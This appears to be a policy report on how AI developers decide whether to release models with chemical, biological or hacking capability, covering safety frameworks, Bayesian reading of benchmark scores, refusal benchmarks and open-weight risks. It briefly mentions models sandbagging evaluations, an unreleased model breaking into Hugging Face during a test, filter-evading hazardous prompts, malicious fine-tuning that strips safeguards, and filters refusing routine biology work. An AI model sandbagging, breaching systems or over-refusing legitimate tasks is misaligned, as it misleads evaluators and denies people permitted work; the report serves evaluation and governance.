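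OpenAI faced a similar decision in August 2026, when it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached its "Critical" level for hacking (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and kept testing. By 1 September it had concluded that the model did meet the threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later it released GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes. The precaution was right in this case, though one case doesn't show how often such warnings prove correct.

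Meta and Anthropic could each have reached a different decision by using the other's argument. Ho and Berg considered Opus 4 broadly as capable as OpenAI's o4-mini, which was already public. Anthropic could have cited o4-mini to argue that Opus 4 added little risk. CWM's biology score was well above the 61% human baseline for WMDP, so Meta could not have used that score alone to rule out the model giving serious help. When the evidence is inconclusive, Meta's argument favours release and Anthropic's favours more protection.

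### The main developers' rules in late 2026

The three leading American developers each publish rules for deciding whether to release a model. Their thresholds for chemical and biological weapons describe help that a model might give a person, not a benchmark score, so evaluators have to infer that help from tests.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps protections at least as strong as Opus 4's for models that could help people with basic technical training. A second threshold covers models that could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

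Anthropic rewrote this policy in February 2026. The previous version committed the company to keeping its models' risks acceptably low whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, because it fears that pausing alone would leave less careful companies in the lead. It also publishes reports on its models' risks every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomed the reports but noted that they still rely largely on what the company chooses to report about itself.

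Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, has a main threshold for severe harm and a new, lower threshold for harm that is significant but not severe. Google may use automated benchmarks as a quick check that an updated model is still below both. A model that reaches neither threshold is acceptable for release under the framework. A model that reaches the main threshold needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

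OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capability. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the High threshold for biology and chemistry, which concerns help to novices. OpenAI treated its August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna as High in biology and chemistry.

These rules are about to change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI considered the framework out of date, since most of it dates from December 2023. One of the company's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do, so it had not been running its new monitoring on it.

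| Developer | Chemical or biological threshold | Help is measured against | How rivals' models can affect the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with basic technical training | No date given for this threshold | Can support release, but needs extra approval if they play a major role |
| Google | Help to people with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm | A world without generative AI | Can count towards judging the remaining risk acceptable |
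| OpenAI | Meaningful help to novices in making known threats | Tools available in 2021 | Can lead OpenAI to adjust its requirements |

A fixed baseline such as 2021 prevents the gradual rise that Meta's method would allow. A model that gives far more help than the tools of 2021 did crosses OpenAI's threshold, even if many rivals' models do too. But all three companies can consider rivals' models when they later decide whether the risk is acceptable. Google reasons that its release probably adds little risk if other public models are as capable and have few protections. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*.

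Anthropic places the most conditions on this argument. It has promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from those that others have released. If the comparison with other developers' models plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Otherwise the chief executive and one other officer can approve it.

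### How much a low score should reassure

Suppose that 10% of new models are dangerous, meaning that they would give attackers serious help if released without extra protection. Suppose also that 95% of harmless models score low on a knowledge test, while only 20% of dangerous ones do. If $D$ means dangerous, $H$ harmless and $L$ a low score, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a low-scoring model is dangerous:

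$$P(D \mid L) = \frac{P(L \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(L \mid D)\,P(D) + P(L \mid H)\,P(H)} = \frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.95 \times 0.9} \approx 2.3\%.$$

The low score has reduced the probability that the model is dangerous from 10% to 2.3%. Now suppose that 80% of dangerous models score low, because they are sandbagging or because unlearning has suppressed knowledge that an attacker could recover. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 models.

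| | 20% of dangerous models score low | 80% of dangerous models score low |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models with low scores | 20 | 80 |
| Harmless models with low scores | 855 | 855 |
| Probability of danger after a low score | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Dangerous models with high scores | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless models with high scores | 45 | 45 |
| Probability of danger after a high score | 64% | 31% |

In the second case, a low score reduces the probability only from 10% to 8.6%, so the developer learns almost nothing from it. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But a developer can find out which column better fits its own model by trying to recover hidden knowledge through further training.

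The difference can change the decision. Suppose the extra protections cost 1 unit, and releasing a dangerous model without them would cause an expected 20 units of harm, all of which they would prevent. They are worth adding if

$$P(D \mid L) \times 20 > 1,$$

which means a probability above 5%. At 2.3% the developer would skip them, and at 8.6% it would add them. The harm from a pandemic could be vastly more than 20 times the cost of a filter, so even 2.3% could be far too high. This is the best argument for Anthropic's decision on Opus 4.

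A high score is also weaker evidence of danger now that most strong models do well on WMDP, including many that are presumably harmless. If only 30% of harmless models and 5% of dangerous ones scored low, a low score would cut the probability of danger from 10% to 1.8%, but a high score would raise it only to 13%. A developer whose model scores 90% on WMDP therefore needs to run harder tests.

### Testing willingness separately

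When a company runs a model on its own servers, the release decision also depends on whether users can get dangerous help from it, which a knowledge score doesn't measure.

SecureBio's BioTIER measures refusals with 542 prompts written by experts. The prompts fall into three risk tiers:

- the most dangerous subjects, which SecureBio thinks developers should restrict;
- risky research that should be open to verified researchers;
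- harmless or borderline biology that everyone should be able to ask about.

A model should refuse the 398 prompts in the first two tiers when an ordinary user sends them, and answer the 144 in the third. Separate scores for the two groups are necessary because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first group.

SecureBio reruns the test after release and has found large changes. Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of the hazardous prompts in early October 2026 and about 80% a month later, a drop of roughly 34 prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose from 46% to 74%. Its earlier refusals were all "soft", while nearly all the later ones were blocks by a filter, which suggests that Google had added or tightened one. Claude Opus 5.5 began answering many more of the harmless prompts that autumn but still refused about 99% of the hazardous ones.

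A refusal score measured before release can therefore be out of date within weeks. A developer that relies on refusals to justify a release should keep running the test after release and decide in advance how large a drop in the score would require action.

BioSecBench-Refusal tests whether a model can recognise a hazard hidden in ordinary-looking work, which BioTIER doesn't test. It consists of the 61 routine and 46 hazardous tasks by Wintermute, Watson and colleagues, and LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes the results in more detail. Nearly all of the 16 systems refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Systems that refused more of one kind also refused more of the other, with a correlation of 0.91.

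According to LatchBio, refusals depend mostly on the wording of a request. Legitimate papers on infectious disease are full of words such as "pathogen", while the experts who wrote the hazardous tasks avoided obvious warning words. Filters caused most of the refusals. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%.

The hazardous tasks were written to get past filters, so a filter that did badly in this comparison might still stop an attacker who asked for help in plain terms. But an attacker can also learn to avoid the words that trigger a filter, and even the strictest system refused only 62% of the hazardous tasks. Developers therefore need to test with both plain requests and requests written to evade filters.

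Instead of asking the models to do each task, LatchBio also asked them to judge whether someone should accept it. GPT-5.5 and Grok then rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13%. With 46 tasks, the increase is at most about three tasks, so it is only weak evidence that reasoning about a request helps a model to spot a hidden danger.

### When users can remove the safeguards

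If Anthropic had published the weights of Opus 4, it would have given up its filters, monitoring and security measures. Google guards the weights of its most capable models for the same reason.

If the developer of an open-weight model can't rule out that it would give someone serious help in causing harm, the developer can keep the weights private and offer the model through its own servers, or train a new version on filtered data. Better filters on the model would not solve the problem. A good BioTIER score should count for very little, because users can change the behaviour it describes.

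The knowledge score should come from the most capable version of the model that someone else could make. Meta did not test CWM after malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This may be true of most attackers, but one expert could alter the model and share the result with everyone else. OpenAI had already tested gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning.

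CWM refused none of the WMDP biology or chemistry questions, so removing its refusal training would probably not have raised those scores much. Further training on biology could still have added knowledge. Without testing this, Meta could not know whether CWM would remain behind the other three models after the same training.

Releasing weights is also permanent. OpenAI could fix the drop in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals before release, and could also have done so afterwards. If someone finds a much better way to use an open-weight model a year after its release, the developer can't withdraw the model. This permanence increases the expected harm from a dangerous model in the calculation above. If that harm is 50 units instead of 20, the developer should act on any probability above 2%, so even the more reassuring result of 2.3% would be too high.

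But acting now means withholding the weights, which has a bigger downside than adding a filter because researchers would lose a model they could study and adapt. Under Google's framework, the benefits of releasing weights can outweigh the risks. A developer that relies on this should say what the benefits are and who would lose them if it kept the weights private.

### What to publish with a score

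Readers can judge how much a score should count towards a release only if the developer publishes enough about the test. A useful result would state:

1. Which version of the model the evaluators tested, on what date, and with which safeguards switched on. If users will get a different version, the developer should explain how it differs. For an open-weight model, it should include scores after fine-tuning.

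2. How hard the evaluators tried to get the best performance. Meta let all four models write up to 65,536 tokens and tried several sets of instructions. CWM did best on the text-only biology and chemistry questions with no general instructions at all, which Meta could not have known without trying.

3. How many questions the model refused and how the evaluators counted them. Meta reported that gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions, too few to affect the comparison. Scores for willingness should be separate, with one for hazardous requests and one for legitimate ones.

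4. How well a model could do without the knowledge. For WMDP biology, this means giving the score for always picking the longest answer, the model's score on the 868 robust questions, and the results of any search for contamination. Meta's biology scores cover all 1,273 questions, so shortcuts may account for part of each one.

5. How uncertain the score is, and whether the interval covers the choice of questions or only the variation between runs. Meta's intervals include both. If the argument depends on a comparison, the developer should also give an interval for the difference between the models.

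6. What finding would have changed the decision, preferably written down before the test. Meta could have promised, for example, to withhold CWM's weights if a fine-tuned version beat the best comparison model by more than five points on the virology test. If no plausible score would have changed the decision, the developer should say so, because readers will otherwise assume that the test mattered.
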